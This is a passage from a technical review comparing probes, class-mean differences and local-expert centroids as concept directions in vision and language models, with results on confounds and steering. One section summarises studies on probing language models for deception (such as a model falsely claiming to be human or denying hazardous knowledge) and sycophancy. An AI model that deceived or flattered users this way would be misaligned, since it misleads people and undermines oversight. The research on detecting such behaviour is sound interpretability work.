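Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues planted nothing. They used ResNet50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and took labelled photographs of 148 kinds of object from the Broden collection. Each probe learned from 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. To find out how much of a probe's success could come from the scene around the object, they built a second probe that had never seen the object. For "horse", the procedure is:

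1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on a further pool of pictures without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly accepts.
3. Train a second probe to distinguish these 50 false positives from the 50 horse-free pictures of the first step. None of its training pictures contains a horse.
4. Test both probes on the same new pictures, 100 with horses and 100 without, and compute the cosine similarity of their directions.

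On average across the 148 objects, the ordinary probes classified 81% of the test pictures correctly and the second probes 74%. The mean cosine similarity between the two was 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that share a room, had a similarity of 0.44.

The false positives suggest what the probes had learned. Those for "car" showed roads and buildings, and those for "building" showed a lot of sky. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also removed the second direction from the first by subtracting the part they had in common,

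$$v_{\text{cured}}=v-(v_{\text{fp}}\cdot v)\,v_{\text{fp}},$$

where $v$ is the ordinary direction and $v_{\text{fp}}$ the one learned from false positives, both of length 1. They then generated synthetic images that activate each direction strongly. For "car", the image for the ordinary direction contained vegetation and stretches of road, and these were much fainter after the subtraction.

The 74% is strong evidence that context alone is enough to detect most of these objects fairly well, and therefore that high accuracy doesn't show that a probe detects the object itself. The figure doesn't measure how much an ordinary probe relies on context, because a probe could in principle ignore it.

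The similarity of 0.62 addresses that question more directly, but the procedure inflates it. Step 2 selects pictures that score high along the first direction, so the second direction, learned from those pictures, will tend to resemble the first. The two probes also share their negative examples. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are unrelated noise vectors of equal length, $A-C$ and $B-C$ have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain $C$. With only 50 negatives and far more dimensions than pictures, a good part of the 0.62 could come from this overlap. Using new negatives for the second probe would remove the overlap.

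### Class means on everyday photographs

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared several kinds of direction on the same objects. They set the classification threshold for a class-mean difference halfway between the two centroids' scores. They tested each direction on the original pictures and on the versions with random backgrounds.

Besides accuracy, the experiments measured how much of each direction's positive evidence came from the object itself. ResNet50's activations form a grid, with a list of channel values at each position in the picture, so a probe's score is a sum of contributions from the positions. The fourth column below gives the share of positive contributions that fell inside the object's outline. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between directions for different objects, which should be low if each direction is specific to its object.

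| Direction | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on random backgrounds | Evidence on the object | Similarity between objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.086 |
| Class-mean difference | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.206 |
| Trained on object outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.336 |
| Trained probe, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.073 |
| Class-mean difference, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.362 |
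| Trained on object outlines, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.055 |
| Average of the trained and outline directions, pooled | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.055 |

The class-mean difference did slightly worse than the trained probe on the first three measures, and its directions for different objects were more than twice as similar to each other as the probe's were. The researchers usually could not tell the two methods apart in pictures of what the directions respond to, so they left class means out of most visual comparisons. They describe the average cosine similarity between the two methods' directions as surprisingly high.

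With 10 training pictures, the two methods gave nearly identical directions, but with 50 the directions differed. The similarity with 10 is plausible because, when there are very few pictures in a high-dimensional space, almost every picture lies on the margin, so a max-margin probe comes close to comparing plain averages.

As Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues raised the number of pictures per class from 10 to 250, trained probes became more accurate on both ordinary pictures and random backgrounds, but class-mean differences did not. With more data, the synthetic images for "dog" made from a trained probe's direction came to emphasise eyes and snouts, while those made from the class-mean difference barely changed even with 1,000 pictures. They explain this with a feature that appears in 99 of 100 positive examples. The one counterexample hardly moves the average, but a trained probe can adjust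 its boundary to fit it.

The low accuracies on random backgrounds may have causes other than a poor concept direction. Some objects fill as little as 1% of the picture, so even a perfect direction might give low accuracy when everything else is random. A new background can also raise or lower all the scores together. If they all fall below the threshold, accuracy drops to 50% even though pictures with the object still score higher than pictures without it. A ranking measure such as AUROC would distinguish this case from one in which the direction no longer detects the object at all.

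### What helped: outlines and pooling

Directions that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained on object outlines gave the best results on random backgrounds. An ordinary probe gets one label per picture, but these directions are trained with a label for each position in the picture, positive inside the object's outline and negative elsewhere. Training adjusts the direction until each position's contribution matches its label. This breaks the link between object and context. In a picture of a car on a road, the positions on the road are negative examples, so a direction that responds to roads makes errors in the same pictures where responding to roads would help an ordinary probe.

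The method has drawbacks. It requires outlines, which only make sense for concepts that occupy a definite area, and the resulting directions tend to favour textures. For "car", they responded to shiny metal, while the ordinary probe responded to wheels and road. The directions were also the weakest detectors on ordinary pictures.

Spatial pooling requires fewer resources. It adds up each channel over all positions before training, so the probe must give a channel the same weight everywhere. Without pooling, the "building" probe relied heavily on the upper corners of the picture, possibly to detect sky, and pooling made this much rarer. Pooling also raised the trained probe's accuracy on random backgrounds from 0.551 to 0.571.

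For the class-mean difference, the gain from 0.535 to 0.539 was within the variation between repeated runs. This is expected because pooling the activations and then subtracting the averages gives the same result as pooling the class-mean difference. If road is more common in the pictures with cars, the road channels still have a higher average after pooling. Averaging a pooled trained direction with a pooled outline direction gave the best compromise, with 84.8% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 58.6% on random backgrounds.

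### Does correlated context explain the disagreement?

The bias formula predicts the main results of both studies. A class-mean difference should ignore a bird's random tail but include the roads around cars, and adding more pictures of the same kind should not remove the roads. Consistent with this, *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that "beard" and "necktie", which often occur together in photographs of men, get similar directions. It proposes a way to separate them after training.

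Differences in scoring, rather than context, explain part of the apparent conflict. Pahde and colleagues scored directions mainly by their angle to the true concept direction, while Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues scored them mainly by how well they classify. Trained probes classified better than class means in both studies, including on planted concepts with few confounds. On everyday photographs, their lead was 2.5 percentage points with the original backgrounds and 1.6 with random ones. The lead should have grown with random backgrounds if class means relied more on context than trained probes did.

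Another measure at first seems to show that class means rely more on context. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues changed each picture in four ways and computed how closely the resulting change in the activation aligned with each direction. The table gives the average absolute cosine, so 0 means that the change had no component along the direction.

| Change to the picture | Trained probe | Class-mean difference | Trained on object outlines |
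|---|---|---|---|
| Random background | 0.062 | 0.092 | 0.010 |
| Mirror image | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Added noise | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.009 |

Changing an image's background moved its activation about 1.5 times as far along the class-mean difference as along the trained direction. But mirroring the image, which leaves the context intact, gave about the same ratio, and adding noise gave a slightly higher one. Class-mean differences therefore seem more sensitive to changes of any kind. The researchers attribute this to these differences lying in regions where activations are dense, so that more changes interfere with them.

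The photographs give good evidence that class means absorb context, but little evidence that they absorb more of it than trained probes do with 50 pictures per class. There is good theoretical support for the claim that class means have an advantage when distractors are independent but not when context is correlated, but neither study tested it by varying only the correlation. A researcher could do so with Pahde and colleagues' skin photographs by planting a timestamp and a ruler in the same pictures, raising the correlation between them from 0 to 0.9, and measuring both the angle to the true timestamp direction and the accuracy on pictures with only one of the two. If the explanation is right, the class-mean difference should be closer to the timestamp direction than the trained probe is at zero correlation, and should turn towards the ruler as the correlation rises.

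## What do experiments on language models show about class centroids?

The claim that class-mean differences are better concept directions than trained probes comes largely from experiments on truth in language models. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that on larger models the two kinds of direction classified unfamiliar statements about equally well, but steering with class-mean differences changed the models' answers more. Later studies have mostly found that class-mean differences steer better, while logistic regression probes tend to classify better. Both methods fail badly at classification when a strong confound in the training data reverses in the test data.

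### Separating truth from plausibility

True sentences also tend to be more plausible, so a truth probe may detect plausibility instead. To study truth separately, Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" and "x is larger than y". They also wrote versions of the city and translation statements with "not". After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. Truth and log probability are therefore negatively correlated in the negated statements:

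| Statements | Plain | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | −0.89 |

A probe that detects only plausibility should do well on the plain statements and worse than chance on the negated ones.

A further control uses 10,000 texts that make no factual claim. Each ends with either the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) or the 100th most likely, according to LLaMA-13B's predictions. A probe trained on these texts learns to detect plausibility, so its accuracy on true and false statements shows how well plausibility alone can classify them.

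To choose which activations to use, they copied activations from a prompt with a true statement into one with a false statement and recorded where this changed the model's answer. One group of activations that changed it was at the end of the statement, including its full stop, so they computed their directions from that group.

### Classifying unfamiliar statements

Marks and Tegmark compared class-mean differences, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search, the unsupervised method that Farquhar and colleagues tested with planted words. They computed each direction from one or two datasets and tested it on the others. On LLaMA-2-7B, class means did worse than the other two methods. On the 13B and 70B models, all three did about equally well. For example, every method scored above 95% on statements translating Spanish words after training only on statements comparing the sizes of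 two numbers.

Probes trained on the plausibility texts classified the plain translations accurately but did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and plausibility were negatively correlated. The truth probes must therefore have detected more than plausibility. This is true of both the logistic probes and the class means, so it isn't evidence that class means resist the confound better.

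Adding negated city statements to the plain ones used for training also improved accuracy on other datasets, mainly on the negated translations. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the models represent a feature such as "close association", which links "Beijing" with "China". This feature correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Combining the two kinds of statement largely cancels the correlation, so the improvement comes from the data, and either method can benefit from it.

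Whether a probe picks up such a feature also depends on the layer, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained logistic probes on plain city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified new plain statements almost perfectly. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements, meaning they ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers, trained on the same statements, classified both kinds well.

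To explain the change, Poulis and colleagues compared two directions, one that separates true from false the same way in all statements and one whose sign flips when the statement contains "not". At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more. In statements without "not", the two features match perfectly, so the probe will mostly follow whichever one the layer represents more strongly. The same should be true of class means, but they tested only logistic probes.

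### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) separates the correct answer from the answer that a model gives. It fine-tunes eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt mentions Alice, but follows a plausible but wrong rule if it mentions Bob. On addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a result whose first digit is one too high. On product reviews, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

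The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. In Alice's prompts, the model's output always matches the correct answer, which makes the output a confound. A probe that detects the output will often be wrong on Bob's prompts.

The most demanding test used the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by the share of a performance gap that it recovered:

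$$\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. In the demanding test, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling averaged 0.87. Some probes used contrast pairs, for which the researchers ran the model on the same question once with a "true" answer added and once with a "false" answer added, then gave the probe both activations.

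| Method | All of Alice's questions to Bob's | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Class-mean difference | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Class-mean difference on contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The first version of the study found that class-mean differences generalised best, but in the final version logistic regression is ahead in three of the four direct comparisons. Class means lead only in the demanding test without contrast pairs, by 0.01, or about 0.003 in AUROC. They also lose less accuracy than logistic regression when the questions become harder, at least without contrast pairs.

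The ranking also varies with the model and the fine-tuning method. On Mistral 7B, class means recovered 0.74 of the gap in the demanding test and logistic regression recovered 0.63. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead of training a small low-rank update, class means recovered 0.57 and logistic regression 0.63, averaged over nearly all the models.

The results for individual datasets suggest that confounds may play a role. Mallen and colleagues warn that scores on two datasets are too noisy to use. Without contrast pairs, logistic regression led on the four other language and geography datasets they report for the demanding test, and class means led on all five arithmetic datasets. For example, logistic regression recovered 0.83 and class means 0.65 on judging whether one sentence contradicts another, while logistic regression recovered 0.74 and class means 0.87 on addition.

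The bias formula offers a possible explanation, which the researchers did not test. In ordinary text, Bob's wrong rules often agree with the right answer, since positive reviews contain more positive words, so a class-mean difference includes some of Bob's rule. In arithmetic, a result cannot be both correct and one too high in its first digit, so Bob's rule correlates negatively with the right answer. The class-mean difference then includes the opposite of Bob's rule, which helps on questions where Bob is wrong. However, the lead on three of the arithmetic datasets was 0.04 or less, and the pattern was weaker when the probes were trained on all of Alice's questions.

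The scores in the table also depend on the choice of layer. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as at its best layer. In later layers, logistic probes sometimes followed the model's wrong output on Bob's prompts.

### A confound that reverses

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a known confound in language models. One of the concepts is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and the confound is whether a relative clause follows it, as in "The grandfather that the father visits". In the training data, 95% of the singular subjects have no relative clause and 95% of the plural ones have one, a correlation of 0.9. The researchers tested the directions on data with the same correlation, on balanced data, and on data where the correlation was reversed.

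The same experiment was also run on harmful and harmless requests, where the confound was whether the request was direct or disguised, for example as role-play. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 20 runs. A probe that detected only the confound would score 95% when the correlation was the same as in training and 5% when it was reversed.

| Concept and model | Same correlation: class means | Same correlation: logistic | Reversed: class means | Reversed: logistic |
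|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2, layer 10 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 6.0 | 19.2 |
| Number, GPT-2, layer 11 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 6.0 | 31.3 |
| Number, Gemma-2B | 93.3 | 92.5 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| Number, Ministral-3B | 93.3 | 92.9 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Harm, Gemma-2B | 94.7 | 94.5 | 44.0 | 46.5 |
| Harm, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 10 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 24.0 | 33.6 |
| Harm, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 15 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 22.7 | 37.2 |

For grammatical number, the class-mean differences classified almost exactly as if they detected only the relative clause. They scored 50.0% on balanced data with all three models. Logistic regression was 1 to 25 percentage points more accurate in every reversed test, but still scored below 50% in all of them.

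Trained probes did worse here than in the simulated garments, where a least-squares probe ignored a strong confound because the concept had very little noise. GPT-2's activations did contain the information, because a method that Karlekar and colleagues designed to use labels for the confound reached 84.5% on the reversed data at layer 10. Ordinary logistic regression did not find that information when the correlation was 0.9.

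Other tests in the study changed the source or subject of the text. On a balanced set of 400 requests from a new dataset, Gemma-2B's class-mean direction for harm scored 65.2%, and its logistic regression direction scored 65.7%. For toxic statements, the researchers trained directions mostly on statements about LGBTQ people and tested them on mixtures made up mostly of statements about other groups. Logistic regression scored 3 to 8 points higher than class means in all three combinations of model and layer.

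### Detecting deception

Some newer comparisons of lie detectors report larger differences between the methods, but they cover few models. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on honest and deceptive responses from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on four other kinds of lie at two depths of the network. The average AUROC was 0.41 for class means and 0.47 for logistic regression, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

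All of the difference comes from one test set, in which the model has to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. On that test set, logistic regression scored 0.76 at the shallower layer and 0.84 at the deeper one, while class means scored 0.62 and 0.44. On the other three test sets, logistic regression averaged 0.36 and class means averaged 0.37. At the deeper layer, class means did not pick up a signal that logistic regression did, but this happened on one test set with one model.

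When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, both methods had an AUROC of 0.19 or less. A probe that had learned nothing would score about 0.5, so these probes must have detected something that correlated with lying in the training data but with honesty in the test data. Moustafa and colleagues did not identify what it was.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared logistic regression with class means on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same procedure for three behaviours. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, such as a dam that might fail, but class means were better at detecting sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim.

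Bajwa and Poesio think the data partly explain the exception. All the sycophantic replies in the training data agree with the user, but so do 29% of the candid ones, because the user is sometimes right. Agreement is therefore a confound, and by the bias formula, the class-mean difference contains it with a weight of 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. The test data are claims about arithmetic, but they are constructed the same way, so a direction that detects agreement should do well on them too. The better score therefore does not show that the class-mean difference captures sycophancy itself.

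These two studies are weaker evidence than the experiments with grammar and harmful requests, which controlled the confound and covered several models. None of this work suggests that class means protect a classifier from confounds.

### Changing a model's answers

Class means have done better in interventions. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 two labelled examples followed by a new statement and the words "This statement is:". They added a truth direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones. To make the directions comparable, they scaled each so that adding it moved the average false statement to the score of the average true one. They then measured how far the answer moved:

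$$\frac{p_{\text{changed}}-p_{\text{false}}}{p_{\text{true}}-p_{\text{false}}}.$$

Each $p$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The first is measured on false statements after the intervention, and the other two on false and true statements without it. A result of 0 means the intervention has no effect, and 1 means the model treats false statements like true ones. The measure for true statements works the same way in reverse. The table shows the average of the two measures.

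| Training data | 13B: class means | 13B: logistic | 70B: class means | 70B: logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Cities, plain and negated | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Likely and unlikely texts | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

On the 13B model, class means had a far larger effect than logistic regression, averaging 0.72 against 0.24 over the four sets of true and false statements. On the 70B model, the averages were 0.83 and 0.79, and the logistic direction from plain city statements worked slightly better than the class-mean one. Much of the reputation of class means for steering truth therefore rests on the 13B results. Contrast-consistent search, which needs statements in opposing pairs, scored 0.52 and 0.13 on the 13B model and 0.76 and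 0.80 on the 70B model.

The intervention test also cannot separate truth from plausibility, because all the test statements were plain Spanish translations, for which the two have a correlation of 0.95. On the 13B model, the class-mean direction from likely and unlikely texts had an effect of 0.62 (last row of the table), more than any logistic truth direction, even though those texts had no true or false labels. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the high correlation may explain this, but they also list the effectiveness of these directions as an unanswered question. Repeating the interventions on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would be a better test.

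Adding negated city statements improved the interventions with both methods on both models. Adding "smaller than" statements made probes more accurate on the same translations, but it roughly halved the effect of class means on the 13B model and reduced the effect of logistic regression even more. Data that improve a direction for classification can therefore make it worse for steering.

The quirky models point the same way as the truth experiments on steering. Mallen and colleagues reversed the component of each activation $h$ along a direction $w$ of length 1:

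$$h'=h-2\,\big((h-\mu)\cdot w\big)\,w,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation in the probe's training data. An activation that lay 3 units above the average along $w$ thus ends up 3 units below it. This changed the models' answers much more when $w$ was the class-mean difference than when it came from logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis. The effect was fairly small in the middle layers, however, where class means generalised best.

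### Steering with a confounded direction

Karlekar and colleagues also used their confounded directions to intervene on each model, trying to make it continue a text as if the text's concept label were the opposite, for example by following a singular subject with "are" instead of "is". They divided the probability of the original continuation by that of the opposite one and took the geometric mean over all examples. Lower values are better, and a value below 1 means that the opposite continuation has become more likely on average.

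| Concept and model | Same correlation: class means | Same correlation: logistic | Reversed: class means | Reversed: logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2, layer 10 | 1.68 | 19.2 | 0.31 | 27.8 |
| Number, GPT-2, layer 11 | 1.55 | 18.0 | 0.18 | 25.1 |
| Number, Gemma-2B | 2.06 | 2.84 | 10.3 | 9.18 |
| Number, Ministral-3B | 11.5 | 35.3 | 0.27 | 57.9 |
| Harm, Gemma-2B | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.044 | 0.81 |
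| Harm, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 10 | 0.78 | 1.11 | 3.45 | 7.45 |
| Harm, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 15 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 2.20 | 5.38 |

Class means did better in 13 of these 14 comparisons. On the reversed data, GPT-2's class-mean direction classified only 6% of the subjects correctly, yet it made the wrong verb form more likely than the right one. Both can happen if the direction contains some of the concept and much more of the confound, so that the confound determines the classification while the concept still affects the verb. Belrose's theorem gives a reason to expect this, because adding the class-mean difference moves the score of any linear classifier that predicts the labels, and moves it in the right direction.

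The size of the effect still depended on the confound. On Ministral-3B, the ratio for class means fell from 11.5 to 0.27 when Karlekar and colleagues changed only how often singular and plural subjects had a relative clause. They therefore warn that a low ratio is not enough to show that a direction is useful. They also did not measure whether the interventions changed anything related to the relative clause, which would show how much of the confound the directions included.

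Bajwa and Poesio found that class means steered deception and high-stakes awareness better than logistic regression did, while logistic regression steered sycophancy better. These rankings were the reverse of those for detection. The steering results also depended on whether they measured the model's judgments of a text or its own behaviour. An intervention can change the judgments without changing the behaviour, and the two measures sometimes contradicted each other.

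### Answer letters in steering vectors

Good average results can hide failures on individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) computed class-mean steering vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat for 40 datasets, most of them about a model's behaviour or personality. Each question has two answers, labelled A and B, one of which shows the behaviour. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the two answer letters.

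The researchers added the vector with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how the model's preference for the behaviour changed. Steerability is the slope of the line relating this preference to the multiplier. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, which means that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

Steerability often depended on the format of the answer. Some vectors worked better when A stood for the behaviour, and others when B did. In datasets with yes/no answers, vectors also tended to work better when "Yes" expressed the behaviour. In some datasets, these two features explained much of the variation in steerability between questions.

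Tan and colleagues balanced the letters and words in the training data, so the format was not a confound. By the bias formula, the letters and words should cancel out of the vector.

The format effect must therefore have another cause. Activations may shift differently with the behaviour depending on which letter expresses it, so that no single direction fits both cases, or the vector may raise the model's score for one letter in later layers. Tan and colleagues suspect that the vectors encode spurious factors instead of the behaviour, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It does show that balancing the data is not always enough. It included no logistic directions, so it does not show whether they would be less sensitive to the format.

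Datasets that were easy to steer mostly remained so when the researchers added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The rank correlation between steerability with and without these instructions was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The vectors transferred less well when the instructions changed the model's usual behaviour more, which is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to steer a model away from that behaviour.

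In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to train steering vectors. All seven produced vectors that worked on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs. The vectors worked better when the activation differences between the two answers pointed in similar directions across training examples. They conclude that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

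The seven kinds of prompt often produced vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behaviour, but no kind clearly steered better than the others. At most one of these directions can be exactly the concept's direction, and researchers cannot identify which one, if any, when steering performance is similar.

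## What are local-expert centroids, and can they filter out features a network does not use?

Class means and trained probes use only activations and labels. A local-expert centroid also depends on the weights of the layers that process the activation next, so it can leave out information those layers don't use. The definition comes from the geometry of ReLU networks, which also shows that the method can miss features the network does use.

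### Regions with one linear map each

A unit in a ReLU layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset. It outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a unit with two inputs, shape and colour, that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{shape}+3\cdot\text{colour}-1).$$

The line where shape + 3·colour = 1 divides the possible inputs in two. On one side, the unit is off and outputs zero. On the other, it is on, and its output has a slope of 1 in shape and 3 in colour.

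Each unit in a layer defines one such line, or a hyperplane with more than two inputs. Together the lines cut the input space into regions. No unit switches on or off inside a region, so the layer applies the same linear map plus a constant to every input there. Later layers cut the regions more finely, but a chain of linear maps is still linear, so the whole network also applies one linear map in each smaller region. Walker and colleagues call this map a local expert. In smooth networks such as transformers, the regions are only an approximation, but the Jacobian still gives the local linear map at any input.

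A layer of $K$ ReLU units can have up to $2^K$ regions. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) counted the images in each region of standard image networks and never found two in the same region, so in practice each image has its own linear map.

### Power diagrams and the centroid formula

A Voronoi diagram divides a space among a set of points by assigning each location to the nearest point. A power diagram does the same but gives each point $\mu_q$ an extra number $r_q$, called its radius, that enlarges its territory. A location $x$ belongs to the point with the smallest value of

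$$\lVert x-\mu_q\rVert^2-r_q .$$

The points $\mu_q$ are the centroids. Unlike class centroids, they are not averages of examples, and a centroid can lie outside its own region.

Balestriero and colleagues proved that the regions of a ReLU layer form a power diagram. The argument is short for a single unit, which outputs the larger of two functions, its weighted sum and zero. For any function $a\cdot x+b$, expanding the square gives

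$$\lVert x-a\rVert^2-\big(\lVert a\rVert^2+2b\big)=\lVert x\rVert^2-2\,(a\cdot x+b).$$

Since $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the same for both functions, the function with the larger value has the smaller left-hand side. The slopes $a$ therefore act as the centroid, and $\lVert a\rVert^2+2b$ acts as the radius. For the unit above, the "off" region has centroid (0, 0) and radius 0, and the "on" region has centroid (1, 3) and radius 10 − 2 = 8. At shape 0.5 and colour 1, the left-hand side is 1.25 for "off" and −3.75 for "on", so the unit is on.

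In a layer, every unit outputs its own larger function. The combination that is largest for every unit also has the largest sum, and the slopes of a sum are the sum of the slopes. So the centroid of a layer's region adds up the current slopes of all its units. These slopes are the rows of the layer's Jacobian $J$, which gives

$$\mu=\sum_k a_k=J^{\top}\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. For several layers, $J$ is the product of the layers' linear maps, and the formula stays the same.

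The centroid is thus the gradient of the sum of all the outputs, so it can be computed in one backward pass, while the full Jacobian takes one pass per output. *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) used the row-sum to summarize the Jacobian for this reason.

The geometry does not require equal weights, however. Multiplying each unit's function by any positive number before adding leaves the same combination largest, so the regions stay the same but the centroids change. Centroids are also less closely tied to the regions in deep networks. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* that the combined centroids and radii of several layers do not reconstruct the regions through the power-diagram formula.

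### The Linear Centroids Hypothesis

Under the Linear Centroids Hypothesis of Walker and colleagues, the features that a network component both extracts and uses correspond to linear directions among the component's centroids. Researchers can then apply the usual tools, including probes and class-mean differences, to centroids instead of activations.

Their main argument is that activations contain no information about what later layers do. Suppose a researcher keeps the first ten layers of a network and replaces the later weights. The activations at layer 10 stay the same, and so does every probe or class-mean difference computed from them, even if the new weights ignore a feature that the old ones used. But the centroids of the later layers change with the weights.

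The theory behind the hypothesis assumes that a feature appears as a set of regions with parallel boundaries. In a power diagram, the difference between two neighbouring centroids is perpendicular to the boundary between them. If the boundaries are parallel, these differences all point the same way, so the centroids lie on a line. When a component has several layers, the proof gives a separate line for each region of the earlier layers. One feature may then produce many lines, and a single linear probe may not capture them all.

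A centroid also reflects only the layers inside the chosen component. Suppose a layer outputs ReLU(shape) and ReLU(colour), and the next layer uses only ReLU(shape). The earlier layer's centroid still changes with colour, even though colour doesn't affect the network's output. To filter out features the whole network doesn't use, the component must extend to the network's output. However, Walker and colleagues' test on language models used centroids from a single block in the middle of the network.

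### Four small networks

Four small networks show what centroids can and cannot detect. In each, shape is fixed at 0.5, and colour is 0 for a blue garment and 1 for a red one. The results for the last two come from the formula, not from published experiments.

| Case | Output | Effect of changing blue to red | Centroid for blue | Centroid for red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weight | ReLU(shape) | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
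| Gate | ReLU(shape + 3·colour − 1) | +2.5 | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Always on | ReLU(shape + 3·colour + 1) | +3 | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Opposite outputs | ReLU(shape + 3·colour − 1) and its negative | +2.5 and −2.5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When colour has zero weight, the centroid is the same for both colours, so the method filters colour out even though a probe on the inputs detects it perfectly. This works only if colour is independent of the features the network uses. If shape varied and was mostly positive in red garments and mostly negative in blue ones, the centroid would be (1, 0) for most red garments and (0, 0) for most blue ones. A probe could then predict colour from centroids that depend only on shape.

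Training does not guarantee a weight of zero either. Walker and colleagues' study of sparse data shows that any part of the linear map at right angles to an input does not affect the output for that input, so training on the input does not remove it. If every training garment were blue, the weight on colour would keep its random starting value unless something such as weight decay reduced it. The centroid would include that weight.

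With the gate, changing the colour switches the unit on, and a probe can tell red from blue by the centroid. The two garments differ only in colour, so their inputs differ by (0, 1), but their centroids differ by (1, 3), which is 18 degrees away from the pure colour direction. Directions between centroids describe what switches a unit on, so adding one to an activation can change more than the intended concept.

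When the unit is always on, colour changes the output by 3, but the centroid is constant, so a probe cannot detect colour from it. Someone reading the centroid as a saliency map could still see that the network is sensitive to colour, because the centroid's second number is 3. In a large network, recolouring a garment will probably switch at least a few units on or off, which would change the centroid. The change may be very small if most of colour's effect passes through units that stay on, or through the direct connections that let activations skip a layer.

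When the two outputs are opposite, the unit switches on for red, but the two rows of the Jacobian are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), which sum to zero.

All four results follow from how the centroid changes when a unit switches on. It changes by the unit's input weights multiplied by the sum of the unit's effects on all the outputs. Colour is therefore missing from the change if it has no weight in the unit, if no unit switches, or if the unit's effects cancel. Only the first means the network doesn't use colour, so centroids can miss features the network uses as well as drop ones it doesn't.

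### The cost of adding up the outputs

Cancellation is a particular risk in classifiers. A classifier usually computes one score per class, called a logit, and a softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. These add up to 1 whatever the input, so if the component includes the softmax, its centroid is zero for every input.

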